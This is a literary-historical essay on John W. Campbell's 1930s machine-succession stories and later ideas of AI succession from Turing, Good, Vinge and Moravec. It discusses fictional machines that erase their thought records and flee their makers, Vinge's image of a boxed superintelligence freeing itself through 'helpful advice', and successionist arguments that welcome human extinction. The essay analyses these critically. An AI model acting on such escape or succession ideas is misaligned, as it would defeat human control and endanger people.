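# John W. Campbell's stories of machines succeeding humanity, and later ideas of AI succession

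## Machines as humanity's successors before 1932

John W. Campbell (1910–1971), an American science fiction writer and magazine editor, published several stories between 1930 and 1935 in which thinking machines outlast, replace or care for humanity. Readers compare them with later ideas about artificial intelligence, such as the statistician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" and the roboticist Hans Moravec's "mind children", because Campbell's machines also design better machines and may inherit the world from their makers.

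Machine succession means the replacement of humanity by machines as the leading form of intelligence, whether by force, decline or consent. An early text anticipates a later one if it contains the same idea, but a claim of influence also needs evidence that the later author drew on the earlier text, such as a citation or a recollection. Machine succession had been in print for sixty-seven years when Campbell first wrote about it.

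### Samuel Butler

In 1844, the British novelist and future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli was already impressed by machines that make machines. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of the idea, opens with his words on them. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) then gave writers a theory of how such machines might evolve. Samuel Butler (1835–1902), a young Englishman, read Darwin soon after arriving in New Zealand. On 13 June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

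Butler begins by observing that machines advanced by "gigantic strides" from the simple lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, while animals and plants changed slowly. He proposes a mechanical kingdom alongside the vegetable and animal ones, with its own genera, extinct forms and vestigial organs. Human use sorts machines as natural selection sorts living things. Asking what creature will follow man as ruler of the earth, Butler answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argues that people give machines more power every day, and more ability to regulate themselves, an ability that will be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He predicts that humans will in time be the inferior race, and morally inferior too, since machines will be free of envy, greed and guilty conscience.

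Humans will then be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler thinks they may well be better off. People generally treat their animals kindly, and machines will have a reason to do the same, because they will need humans to feed them, repair them and above all build them. He admits that the need for human builders could end, since machines already help to make other machines and people want them to do more of it. That would remove the main reason for machines to treat humans kindly. He ends abruptly by calling for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. If someone objects that this is impossible, he adds, the objection proves that the servitude has already begun.

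Two years later, on 29 July 1865, Butler contradicted himself in the same newspaper with *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly "a drunken night-time study"), later reprinted in his collection *Canterbury Pieces*. He now writes that it is a mistake to "animalise" the machines and expect them to triumph over mankind, as an earlier correspondent (Butler himself) had done. He argues that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. The first stick lengthened an arm, a pocket-book holds its owner's memory, and a railway train is a giant's foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, machines are not a second species that could take over. The important differences are among humans, and Butler remarks, deadpan, that a rich man is a more highly organised creature than a poor one because he commands more limbs.

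Butler put both views into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator visits a country that has destroyed its machinery. He had enlarged the first letter for a London paper in 1865 and then rewrote it again for the novel, as he recalled in his *Preface to the Revised Edition* (1901). The narrator translates the treatise that led to the destruction, *The Book of the Machines*. Its fictional author begins by arguing that nobody can rule out some further kind of mind, since anyone who had seen the earth as a hot, cooling ball would have thought it impossible for conscious beings to come out of it. Machines have little consciousness now, but he says this proves nothing, because a mollusc has little either. He compares the progress machines have made in the last thousand years with the twenty million years for which he supposes conscious beings have existed. He fears "the extraordinary rapidity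 with which they are becoming something very different", rather than any existing machine, and wants people to check the movement while they still can. Some of his readers expect human moral influence to keep the machines in order, but he would not "repose much trust in the moral sense of any machine".

In *The Machines*, the chapter that concludes Butler's treatise, the author acknowledges that stopping would cause suffering. The population has grown because of steam power, and withdrawing it suddenly would be like doubling the population without adding any food. People must choose between suffering now and being overtaken gradually. He complains that many "seem inclined to acquiesce in so dishonourable a future", but he sets out their case at length, and it is a good one. They repeat the hope in the letter of 1863 that machines will treat people kindly, and add that the change will be too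 gradual to shock anyone's pride and may be ten thousand years away, or ten times that. They argue that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing for less money, and have no reason to resent a benefactor merely because it gains more than they do.

The author barely argues back. He says he has "nothing in common" with people who reason like this, and the thought that machines could ever surpass his race horrifies him as much as the thought that his remote ancestors were not human. Butler admired Darwin and accepted that they were not, so the comparison does not help the author's case. The author still wins, and the Erewhonians destroy three centuries of mechanical improvements. Both sides expect machines to overtake humanity, and the author does not dispute that the machines would treat people well. They disagree about whether people should accept being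 overtaken, which is already a question about values rather than engineering.

Butler did not believe the forecast. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872 he called it an "obviously absurd theory" which he had first worked out "for mere fun". He explained that he had put it into *Erewhon* to show how easily ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His hidden target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity by Joseph Butler, an unrelated bishop. In the *Preface to Second Edition* of June 1872 he again denied mocking Darwin, and alluded to a book guilty of "the specious misuse of analogy" without naming it. Butler had a motive for denying it, since some reviewers had taken the chapters as an attack on Darwin, whom he revered. But years later he recalled that he had believed more in the view of machines as limbs, and had given it less space because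 the forecast was more amusing.

This makes it hard to accept Taylor and Dorin's claim that Butler had come to fear by 1872 that machines would harm humankind. They rely partly on a passage about the human body degenerating until it is "purely rudimentary". In the novel, the treatise's one serious opponent expresses that worry, and he defends machines as extra limbs.

### From Forster to Wright

Other writers soon had the same idea, whether or not they got it from Butler. In 1879 George Eliot gave it to a character who, when asked for his source, replies that such notions seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs". E. M. Forster acknowledged a debt to Butler. In his *The Machine Stops* (1909), humanity lives underground and depends so heavily on one Machine for everything that it cannot cope when the Machine breaks down.

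Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) gave English the word "robot". His robots are biochemical, and their makers have left out feelings and the ability to reproduce. They do most of the work in the factory that produces them, but the formula for their living material stays locked in a safe. One of the scientists tries giving them pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters and revolt. At the climax, the besieged humans realise that the formula is all they have to bargain with, because the robots will die out without it. Butler had expected in 1863 that this kind of dependence would keep machines kind to humans, but in the play it does not save the humans.

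In his essay *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal predicted that people would gradually replace their own bodies, without any revolt by machines. Eventually a living brain would sit in a mechanical housing with artificial senses and could join other brains in a compound mind. The species might then split, with the mechanised branch leaving for space and unaltered people remaining on Earth under its supervision, perhaps without knowing it. Bernal's successors are former humans, an idea that takes Butler's theory of machines as limbs to its conclusion.

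S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* appeared in the American magazine *Weird Tales* in September 1929. It has three episodes, which Glenn (2022) summarises in *Radium Age AI*. In the first, a scientist tells the British Association for the Advancement of Science that machines will take over humanity's privileges. In the second, intelligent machines are everywhere and people have almost stopped having children. In the third, the last living man, who does not know he is the last, is drawing a picture, one of the few tasks that still require human imagination. He fails to finish it properly, and the penalty is death. Wright's machines no longer need human servants and, as Taylor and Dorin point out, design their own offspring. In Wright's telling, only a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery and the means of rebuilding it could have prevented this. Butler had proposed such a war as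 a joke, but Wright mentions it as a chance that humanity missed.

### Campbell and *The Metal Horde*

Campbell was nineteen and a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when his own first story on the theme was published. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who later founded cybernetics, reportedly taught him there. Campbell wrote for the pulps, the cheap fiction magazines of the day, and in 1937 became editor of one of them, *Astounding Stories*. In that job he shaped much of American science fiction.

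Campbell's *The Metal Horde* (*Amazing Stories*, April 1930) is mostly about a space war. In 1961 a crewless fleet from the star Sirius reaches the solar system after a 1,600-year flight and lands on Mars. Machines dig up the soil, transmute it into the elements they need and turn out a finished warship every eleven seconds. Other machines build copies of themselves, so their number grows in what the narrator calls a "geometrical series". Butler could "hardly yet" conceive of machines with reproductive organs, but here reproduction is the invaders' main weapon. Earth, Venus and Mars together make about 5,000 ships an hour, while the invaders' fleet eventually passes two hundred million.

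The victorious humans learn where the machines came from only near the end. A human-like people on a planet of Sirius had built better and better calculating machines, until one man used them to design a machine for equations that the existing ones could not solve. He stated the problem wrongly, so the new machine could solve only simple problems, but when someone gave it irrelevant data, it picked out the facts that mattered. Machines had built other machines for decades, and now they designed them as well. Within ten years there was a brain the size of a building, bolted to the floor, that could set its own problems. Sirian man, the narrator says, "began a rapid decline, for the machines did all his work". One problem the brain set itself was how to release the energy of matter, and with that energy it designed a second brain that could move.

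Some of the Sirians saw the danger. They studied the human brain, learned how to give a machine "devotion, loyalty, or gratitude", and built one. The loyal machine advised them to destroy the existing brains and replace them with others made on its own principle. The advice came too late. The mobile brain's makers could consult a record of its every thought, and one day they found the record destroyed. By the next day the brain had left the planet, taking a spaceship and a set of smaller machines that obeyed its thoughts. It hid for decades on the system's outermost planet, then came back and within a week killed everyone except a group of scientists and their companions who had escaped in a ship ten miles across.

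Those survivors lived in hiding for nearly a century before they destroyed the chief brain. Its subordinates were all equally powerful and each wanted to rule, but they could express only their actual thoughts, so none could lie well enough to form an alliance. They fought until one was left, and the survivors used a new weapon to drive it into space, where it eventually reached Mars. The humans of the solar system defeat it with a ray that stops matter from turning into energy, but lose more than fifteen million lives. They destroy the captured brain without examining it and keep the worker machines, refitted for radio control. The narrator concludes that "man will never experiment on the lines of the machine-brain".

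Campbell's first machine succession is violent and temporary, and it ends in a narrower ban than the Erewhonians'. The humans give up machines that think for themselves and keep the ones that build. Nobody in the story argues that the machines deserved to succeed humanity, although the narrator partly sympathizes with them. To readers who ask why a machine would want to exist, he replies that people cannot say what they live for either, and that a machine has less reason than a human to pass out of existence. Campbell was much friendlier to the machines two years later, in *The Last Evolution*.

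It is unclear whether Campbell had read Butler, whom he does not mention in *The Metal Horde*. Taylor and Dorin can cite Forster's own acknowledgment of his debt to Butler, but for Campbell they offer only a likeness between *Erewhon* and his later story *The Machine*. Butler therefore anticipated Campbell, but the likeness does not show that he influenced him. Campbell did not need Butler as a source, because the pulps had already used much of the material. Glenn lists Michael Williams's *The Mind Machine* (1919), in which living machines drive people out of the cities, and Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* (1926), in which an artificial metal brain builds an army of robots three hundred feet tall. Campbell also had a real machine to draw on. His hero works out his winning ray on a giant descendant of the integraph, an equation-solving machine that, as the hero remarks, MIT developed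 in 1927. The narrator cites that calculating machine to people who doubt that a machine can have intelligence.

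## Campbell's stories of 1932 to 1935 and how historians read them

### *The Last Evolution*

In *The Last Evolution*, Campbell (1932) reversed the roles he had used two years earlier in *The Metal Horde*, so that living creatures invade and machines defend humanity. The story appeared in *Amazing Stories* in August 1932 and takes place in 2538. Almost ten billion people were alive in 2100 but only two million in 2500, a fall that Campbell never explains. Machines do all the necessary work and live "very happily" among themselves, while most people play games and fight mock battles. A few people still do science alongside the machines, because the two have different kinds of imagination. A machine can follow any idea to its conclusion and is always right in the end, while a human can jump to the conclusion without knowing how.

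The invaders, whom the narrator calls the Outsiders, come from another star in a hundred ships. Their green beams kill all living things, even microbes, but do not harm machines. The machines remember no wars and find it hard to believe that anyone would destroy merely to possess, but they accept the word of a human scientist named Roal. They defeat the first fleet, with nearly ten thousand more ships a few days behind it. Roal points out that the Outsiders are killing the intelligent life and sparing the machines, their deadliest enemy. He tells the machines that they are already far more intelligent than people and can change overnight, whereas humans need thousands of years. Before he finishes, one machine works out how the Outsiders' force-screen operates and builds it into its own body.

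Nearly all the science machines then pool their knowledge in a new machine, F-1, which they finish in a day. F-1 asks Roal what he is thinking. He is wondering why the electron in a hydrogen atom never falls all the way into the proton, and guesses that the forces between them might curve space shut. F-1 cannot reach that step by logic, but finds that "working backwards, it is perfect". F-1 burns out its own generators using the idea to build F-2, a machine half Roal's size that runs on the annihilation of matter. F-2 could repair F-1, but says "It is not worth it, my type is better" and takes it apart atom by atom.

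F-2 still cannot save humanity. Its small fighting machines meet the main fleet in space, but 9,633 ships get through and sweep the Earth from pole to pole. F-2 had thought that no screen could stop the green beams. At the last moment it finds one that can, but it can shelter only two people, Roal and his colleague Trest, and nothing else on Earth is left alive.

Trest asks whether their own survival is worth it. Roal replies that nature needed living things to build machines, because life can begin when chemicals mix by chance, but a machine that copies itself is too complex to arise that way. Now that the machines exist, he says, "Life has done its duty", and nature has removed a parasite that would only have held them back. In his view, humans always lived on the work of others, first plants and then machines. They fell ill, died permanently and were useless after a slight injury. "Man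 is gone, and it is better, Trest," he concludes. Roal is an early successionist, someone who thinks it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity.

Roal's argument depends on nature having a goal, and Darwin's theory doesn't give it one. Without that goal, life had no duty to fulfill. Machines are still tougher than people and improve faster, which is a reason to expect them to last longer but not to be glad that people are gone. The plot also contradicts Roal's claim that humans hold the machines back, since F-1 was stuck until Roal had his idea about hydrogen, and F-2's next invention comes from him as well. F-2 gives him a better reason for comfort than he gives himself, saying that the machines fought to save humanity and failed, and promising to go on in humanity's name, "completing the dreams you dreamt".

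Roal has suggested that the last stage of evolution will be a machine made of pure force. F-2 spends the rest of the day and the night building a power plant nearly five hundred feet high to produce one. The first is a small white globe, which tells F-2 that things made of matter are inefficient and that it "can exist quite alone". It then fires, but F-2 has already moved out of the way and uses the power plant to destroy it. Campbell does not explain what F-2 does differently the second time, but the second globe is benevolent. It fills everyone watching with well-being and tells F-2 that the earlier attempt came near "destroying all things". It catches the Outsiders on their way to Mars, turns their flagship inside out and back without damaging it, and sends them home.

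F-2 turns out to be the narrator, writing about 125,000 years later. Millions of beings of force now fill the solar system. F-2 is the last of the metal machines, worn and corroded, and calls both its own kind and Roal's "poor and inefficient". The closing note is apparently by a present-day human who has received the record from the future. The writer has presented the record as fiction because people need hope, but believes it, "for machines are indeed better than man", and asks readers who disagree to think it over. The note makes it hard to dismiss Roal's speech as the grief of a man who has just lost everyone, but it is part of the story and does not prove what Campbell believed.

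The Outsiders also make it unnecessary for any machine to push humanity aside or for any human to agree to go. Roal decides that extinction was for the best only after it has happened, when Trest is the only one left to object out of the two million people who were alive a few days earlier.

### *Twilight* and *Night*

In *Twilight* (Campbell, 1934), humanity declines without any invaders. Campbell signed the story Don A. Stuart, a pen name he also used for *Night* and *The Machine*. Its hero, Ares Sen Kenlin, is a scientist from the year 3059. An experiment sends him seven million years into the future. On the way home he overshoots and lands in 1932, where he tells his story to an estate agent who gives him a lift.

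The people Kenlin met in the future are small and kind, with very large heads. They live for up to three thousand years and have almost stopped having children, with only one birth a month in a city of a hundred thousand. Their ancestors wiped out disease and insects. Each extinction upset the balance of nature and led to others, until only people, dogs and ornamental plants were left. The dogs became intelligent enough to drive small racing machines, but people lost interest in the dogs and they died out too, leaving no other animal that could take humanity's place.

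Kenlin sees at once what has gone wrong: "Man had lost the instinct of curiosity." One of these people can work out a quintuple integral in his head, but does it only because Kenlin asks him to. Kenlin learns more in six months than they have learned in two or three thousand years of living among the machines. The machines keep everything in perfect order, even a city that people abandoned at least 150,000 years ago, where they serve fresh food, tend the gardens and play music in praise of human triumph. Nobody told them to stop, and they do not think about what they are doing, because somebody switched off the machines that could think millions of years ago and nobody remembers how to turn them on.

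In this future, humans have given up leading and the machines that are still running cannot take over. Kenlin tries to change that before he leaves, apparently without asking anyone's permission. He restarts five of the thinking machines, connects them, and orders them to build a curious machine, one "which would have what man had lost", even if it takes them a million years. He says only that this "may help", so the new machine could be meant to rouse the last humans or to replace them. His earlier regret that humanity has no other life form "to make its successor" suggests that he wants a replacement.

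In its October issue, *Astounding Stories* (1935) billed *Night* as the "long-awaited sequel" to *Twilight*. An inventor called Bob is testing an antigravity coil in an aeroplane when it throws him many billions of years forward. The Sun is a dull red and the air lies on the ground as snow. He finds a city on Earth with self-repairing machines, whose designers expected them to last forever but had not allowed for the universe running down. In the extreme cold, electrical resistors became superconductors. The machines kept shutting down to replace the faulty parts, but the new ones failed in the same way, until the power ran out and left repair machines frozen in the middle of their last jobs.

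Bob uses up the city's last stored energy to send a call to Neptune, because he reasons that the builders there must have designed for cold from the start. A glowing metal globe comes for him. It tells him that it is one of "the ultimate development of man's machines", and that humanity was almost gone when the machines came. It says they let the last people die out because they did not yet know enough to save them, and because it was better for humanity to end than to go on sinking, since a species under no pressure declines without limit.

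These machines are "eternally curious", and they arrived when humanity was nearly extinct. Both details fit Kenlin's order, so it seems to have worked. But Campbell never confirms this. Nobody in *Night* mentions Kenlin, and Bob refers to "whoever, whatever designed them".

Kenlin might not have liked the curious machines that resulted. They have investigated everything there is, and have to go on investigating. The one problem left is apparently how to get enough energy to keep going, and they do not want to solve it because running out of energy is their only hope of rest. Bob suspects that they were glad to feed him because he used up some of the last hydrogen. He calls them an imitation of life and says their designer "gave them function and forgot purpose".

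*Night* is also a sobering sequel to *The Last Evolution*. Campbell ended the earlier story with beings of force that are "eternal, and omniscient" and treated this as a triumph, without considering what such beings would do with their time. Kenlin's machines have inherited the quality he most admired in humans, and as a result they are left waiting for the end.

### *The Machine*

In *The Machine*, published in *Astounding* in February 1935, a machine that runs the world decides to give up control. A human-like race on a distant planet built it many thousands of years ago. Taylor and Dorin report that its makers set it the task of making better versions of itself, while mporcius (2021), a science fiction blogger, reports that they told it to improve people's lives. The accounts therefore differ on whether caring for people is a by-product of the machine's self-improvement or its whole purpose.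 In both, the machine comes to do all the work, and over many generations its makers become ignorant and worship it as a god. It leaves so that they will have to learn to live without it.

The Machine reached Earth in the 1950s and did the same there. By the early twenty-second century, as mporcius recounts, it has eliminated disease and keeps the weather warm, and most people spend their days lounging or playing games. A few take up old skills as hobbies. One of them, Tal Mason, has just built a 1940s propeller plane, which the Machine forbids him to fly because it is dangerous. Then every device in the world stops. The Machine announces that it is leaving for humanity's own good, and that the race will survive even if many individuals do not.

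Most people turn to savagery and cannibalism. Mason and other self-taught people move to an abandoned northern city, repair what they can and fight off raids. For a few generations, the Machine's plan seems to be working. Then their descendants drift back south, where food grows on the trees. They stop making an effort and begin to worship the memory of the Machine as "Gaht".

According to mporcius, *The Invaders* (June 1935) takes place three thousand years later, when three-eyed aliens conquer humanity's idle descendants and breed them for strength or intelligence. In *Rebellion* (August 1935), set after another three thousand years, a human official in the aliens' eugenics department learns to lie and secretly breeds people for independence. Their descendants drive the aliens off Earth.

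Taylor and Dorin notice that Butler and Bernal also imagined humans and machines parting, but had the humans decide on it. In Campbell, the machine decides. The people whose future is at stake hardly ever get a say in these stories. Aliens decide humanity's fate in *The Last Evolution*, a time traveller commissions humanity's successor in *Twilight*, and the successors let the last humans go in *Night*.

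### Foresight and literary merit

Taylor and Dorin make the strongest claim for Campbell's foresight. They observe that Wright, Campbell and later Philip K. Dick all imagined machines speeding up their own evolution by designing their successors. In their view, these stories and Butler's before them "strongly foreshadow" the technological singularity, the idea that self-improving machines will soon bring change faster than people can follow. Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 history of AI risk also lists Campbell beside Butler. Neither account shows that later writers on the subject had read Campbell.

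*The Last Evolution* supports the claim up to a point. F-1 builds something better than itself, F-2 does the same, and the whole sequence takes a couple of days. This is the core of what I. J. Good later called an intelligence explosion. But the machines rely on a human for their best ideas, and the process stops at the third step. More than a hundred thousand years later, the beings of force have apparently not designed anything better than themselves, presumably because Campbell made them omniscient, which leaves nothing better to design. He anticipated self-improving machines but did not follow the idea very far. Still, Taylor and Dorin say only that he foreshadowed the singularity, and the first two steps are enough to support that.

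Taylor and Dorin also call the story more optimistic than Wright's *Automata*, because humans and machines live together peacefully and human creativity complements machine logic. This fairly describes how the two get along, but it leaves out that humanity had already shrunk by more than 99.9 per cent before the Outsiders arrived. In *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a chapter of their later book, they find a "darker image" in *The Machine*, and point out that the name of Dwranl, the planet where the Machine was built, is nearly an anagram of Darwin. *The Machine* is darker in that machine care does people more obvious harm, but humanity survives, and the machine gives up its power for people's sake.

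The science fiction writer Lester del Rey introduced a 1976 collection of Campbell's stories. According to mporcius, he suggested that *The Machine*'s idea that machine-made comfort could do harm was new at the time, when every science fiction reader "wished for a day when machines would make everything easy". Forster had already built *The Machine Stops* around that idea in 1909, but del Rey may still be right about readers of the pulps. The theme now seems commonplace to mporcius. He wonders whether Campbell helped to inspire later treatments such as Henry Kuttner and C. L. Moore's *Fury*, but has no evidence of influence.

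Critics who judge the stories as literature tend to prefer *Twilight*. A reviewer in Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures* calls it "an incredible performance", especially for 1934, and contrasts it with the E. E. Smith space adventure that *Astounding* was serialising in the same issue. *The Last Evolution* is closer to Smith's work. A review of the same name on the fan site Telltale Books calls it typical space opera, full of mysterious rays, with no characterisation and humans who seem like machines. The reviewer wonders whether Campbell intended this. He may have, at least in the characterisation, since the narrator is a machine that has outlived the people it describes by more than a hundred thousand years. These criticisms do not affect the claim that Campbell showed foresight, which rests on F-1 and F-2.

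The politics are harder to excuse. mporcius is uncomfortable with *The Invaders*, where aliens enslave people, drug them into mating and kill them when they are too old to work, yet Campbell presents the aliens as benefactors restoring a degenerate race. The same assumption, that easy living ruins the human stock, appears in *The Machine* and the globe's speech in *Night*. It is weak biology, because Mason's descendants lapse within a few generations, too fast for natural selection to have done much to their intelligence. A defender of Campbell could answer that skills and knowledge can disappear that quickly without any change in heredity, and the story works just as well if they do.

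The best available defence of the breeding comes from mporcius, who says that Campbell liked to provoke readers by arguing for outrageous positions, and that he did not leave the aliens as heroes. Later in *The Invaders* the aliens exterminate a strain of humans that shows signs of independence, and in *Rebellion* they lose. Variety SF's *John Campbell's "The Invaders" (short story) & "Rebellion" (novelette)* (2012) treats the two as one long story, only marginally related to *The Machine*. On that reading, the aliens' defeat ends the argument. The rebels win because they have secretly bred people for intelligence and independence, however, so although Campbell turns against the aliens, he leaves selective breeding looking like a good idea in the right hands.

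## Good's intelligence explosion and Moravec's mind children

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He predicted that they would eventually take over, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Because Turing names the book, this is evidence of influence as well as resemblance. He also cites Butler's theory as a serious forecast, though Butler had described it to Darwin as absurd.

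Muehlhauser (2012) notes that the improvement Turing had in mind came from learning rather than from machines designing their successors. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Turing's remark from the same year that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that even then humanity would feel greatly humbled.

### Good's argument

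I. J. Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly follow. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology. Whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of humanity would depend on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

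He developed the idea in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints along with the best-known paragraph of the resulting paper. That paragraph contains a short argument:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
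3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, concludes that the first such machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat, writing on Gizmodo, complains that people who quote the paragraph almost always leave out this condition. They also leave out the paper's opening claim, that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. Good expected the first one to use vast artificial neural circuitry. That prediction was better than his estimate of the date, which was that the machine would more likely than not arrive before the end of the twentieth century.

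The argument works best for a single step. If people built a machine that was better at design than they are, it could presumably improve its own design. Even this is not certain, because Good compares the machine with any one person, while people design computers in large teams. An explosion also requires the step to repeat quickly, with each gain in intelligence leading to a further gain in design. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates Good's idea as each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines, which covers the repetition but not the speed. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the speed explicit in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he saw no reason why progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale".

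Vinge also challenged Good's condition that the machine be docile. He thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over the years, the prisoner could surely give the masters "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. Good planned to control the machine by asking it for advice, but that would help only if the machine were already docile, and people would need some other way of knowing that it was.

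### Good's argument and *The Last Evolution*

F-1 and F-2, the machines that design better machines in *The Last Evolution*, are not ultraintelligent by Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity. F-1 cannot reach Roal's idea about hydrogen by logic. F-2 is better than F-1, but when it leaves to build a being of pure force, it says it will make what Roal "hinted". The first plausible candidate is the benevolent golden globe at the end of the sequence.

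In Good's version, people build the first machine and then machines take over the designing. In Campbell's story, machines already do the designing. A machine called MX-3401 directs the work on F-1, while Roal and Trest lead small groups on other problems. People started the process only in that they had spent centuries developing earlier machines.

The machines improve from one generation to the next mostly in memory and power. F-2 explains that human memory is molecular, the older machines' memory is atomic and its own is electronic, with unlimited capacity. The golden globe keeps its memory in the fabric of space. F-1 blasts atoms for energy, F-2 annihilates matter, and the globe draws on space itself. Campbell says much less about whether each machine is a better designer than the last, though Good's argument depends on that ability.

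Good hoped that people would stay in charge. In Campbell's 2538, humans still rule alongside machines, but F-2 builds a new ruler machine, C-R-U-1, which directs the building of the defending fleet without consulting any of the existing rulers. The machines still remain loyal, because their makers designed them to help and cooperate. This is very close to the aim Good wanted to give machines in 1959. That aim carries over from F-1 to F-2 but fails in the white globe, which attacks its maker.

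F-2's defence, turning the power plant against the globe it created, resembles Turing's idea of controlling machines through their power supply. It works because F-2 still commands more energy than its creation. It would presumably not have worked on the golden globe, which ignores every weapon in the Outsiders' fleet. Campbell had therefore seen, thirty-three years before Good's paper, that a machine built by a loyal machine might not be loyal, though he did not offer a solution.

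### How fast the generations follow

A simple illustration, which is not Good's own, shows how much depends on timing. Suppose that the first generation takes 24 hours to design and build, and that each later one takes half as long as the one before:

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 ÷ (1 − ½) = 48 hours

If the first generation takes 24 hours and each later one takes half as long as the last, the tenth takes less than three minutes, and infinitely many generations fit into two days. If every generation takes 24 hours instead, ten of them take ten days, and there is no explosion in this sense because the pace doesn't increase. Even then, if each machine were twice as capable as the last, the tenth would be 512 times as capable as the first. Improvements might also become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, so that each generation takes longer. If each took twice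 as long as the last, the tenth would take 512 days.

Campbell's timetable follows none of these patterns for long. F-1 takes a day to build. It then makes F-2 in one burst of activity, apparently within minutes, which looks like the start of an explosion. But F-2 works on its power plant from daylight until well after sunset, and the golden globe does not appear until the next sunrise. This third step is much slower than the second, and apparently no fourth step follows.

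The power plant is a huge structure, and physical work on that scale would break the halving pattern outside fiction too. A metal casting cools no faster when the machine that designed it thinks twice as fast. Waiting for people would also break the pattern. If each generation needs one idea from Roal, and Roal takes an hour to have it, every generation takes at least an hour, and an endless series of them would take infinite time.

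### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was less interested than Good in keeping machines under control. In *Mind Children* (1988) he argues that humans already pass on much of what they are through culture rather than genes, and that intelligent machines will eventually carry that culture forward without needing human bodies. He calls these machines children because human minds produce them. He expects them to support humans for a while and then, like grown children, leave to seek their own fortunes while humanity fades away.

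Moravec based his forecast on hardware. He compared the retina's work with that of computer vision programs, scaled up to estimate the computing power of the whole brain, and projected when computers would match it. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine agreed with Moravec that this was ten to forty years away.

In the book, Moravec also describes a way for individual people to join their successors. In his best-known scene, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and scans a thin layer of the brain. It writes a program that imitates the layer, and the patient can press a button to switch between the program and the living tissue. When the patient can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, and the surgeon connects the program to a new mechanical body.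 Moravec thinks the patient has survived, because he identifies a person with the pattern of processes in the brain and body, not the material that carries it out. Someone who thinks a person is a particular living body will conclude that the surgeon has killed the patient and made a very good copy.

Even on Moravec's view, the operation does not preserve humanity for long, because a transferred mind would have to keep changing to compete with minds that had never been human, and in time little of the original would remain. Vinge shares this worry. The best outcome he can ask for is for humans to become their own successors, but he thinks a mind that lives indefinitely must keep growing, and he wonders what "fellow-feeling" it could have with the person it used to be.

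Moravec welcomed the outcome anyway. He expected the machines to be free of the slow pace of biological evolution and to do things in the universe that people never could. He thought that little need be lost, because the machines would have reasons to remember their makers, perhaps down to the workings of individual minds. His *Robot* (1999) predicts that machines will reach human-level reasoning by about 2040 and that people will retire comfortably on the wealth of fully automated industries. He advises humanity to give its mind children every advantage and to bow out when it can no longer contribute. This makes him a more deliberate successionist than Roal, who came to the view only after the event.

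Roal uses the same family language. "The children of men still live," he tells Trest as the green beams approach, and he promises that they will have "a better flesh" that does not sicken or decay. F-2 calls the machines humanity's heirs. Both Roal and Moravec think that biology is too slow and too fragile, and both take comfort in seeing the machines as descendants of the human mind. But Roal calls humanity a parasite, whereas Moravec thinks humans have earned their retirement.

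Campbell's story has no mind transfer, though it has most of what a writer would need to invent it. The machines load their memories into F-1, which passes them on to F-2. They can also read human thoughts, as F-1 does when it follows Roal's reasoning about hydrogen. But when only two people are left alive, nobody suggests storing their minds. F-2 does not move into a body of force either. Each human or machine in the story is replaced by a better type rather than turned into one. Bernal came closer to Moravec's idea in 1929, when he imagined living brains in mechanical housings, though he kept the brain itself.

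### Evidence of influence

Good comes closest to acknowledging the influence of stories like Campbell's. In the paragraph that flyingpenguin reprints, immediately after the condition about docility, he finds it curious that people make "this point" so seldom outside science fiction, and adds that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. "This point" could mean the explosion, the need for control or both. Good evidently knew that fiction writers had made it before him, and *The Last Evolution* is a good example of what he could have meant. But he does not name an author or a story there, and Wright is another candidate, since his machines were designing their own offspring in 1929.

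Scientists had also come close to the idea by then. In 1952 the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch discussed a proposal by the mathematician John von Neumann for a machine that could assemble a copy of itself. McCulloch added that if such a machine could learn, it could make other machines better adapted to its environment. Good could have developed the idea of an intelligence explosion from this work or from Turing's, without reading science fiction. Good's remark shows that he took science fiction seriously, but not that he had read Campbell. Moravec is connected with Campbell only by the similarity of their ideas, and comparing inventions with children is so natural that Moravec didn't need a source for it.

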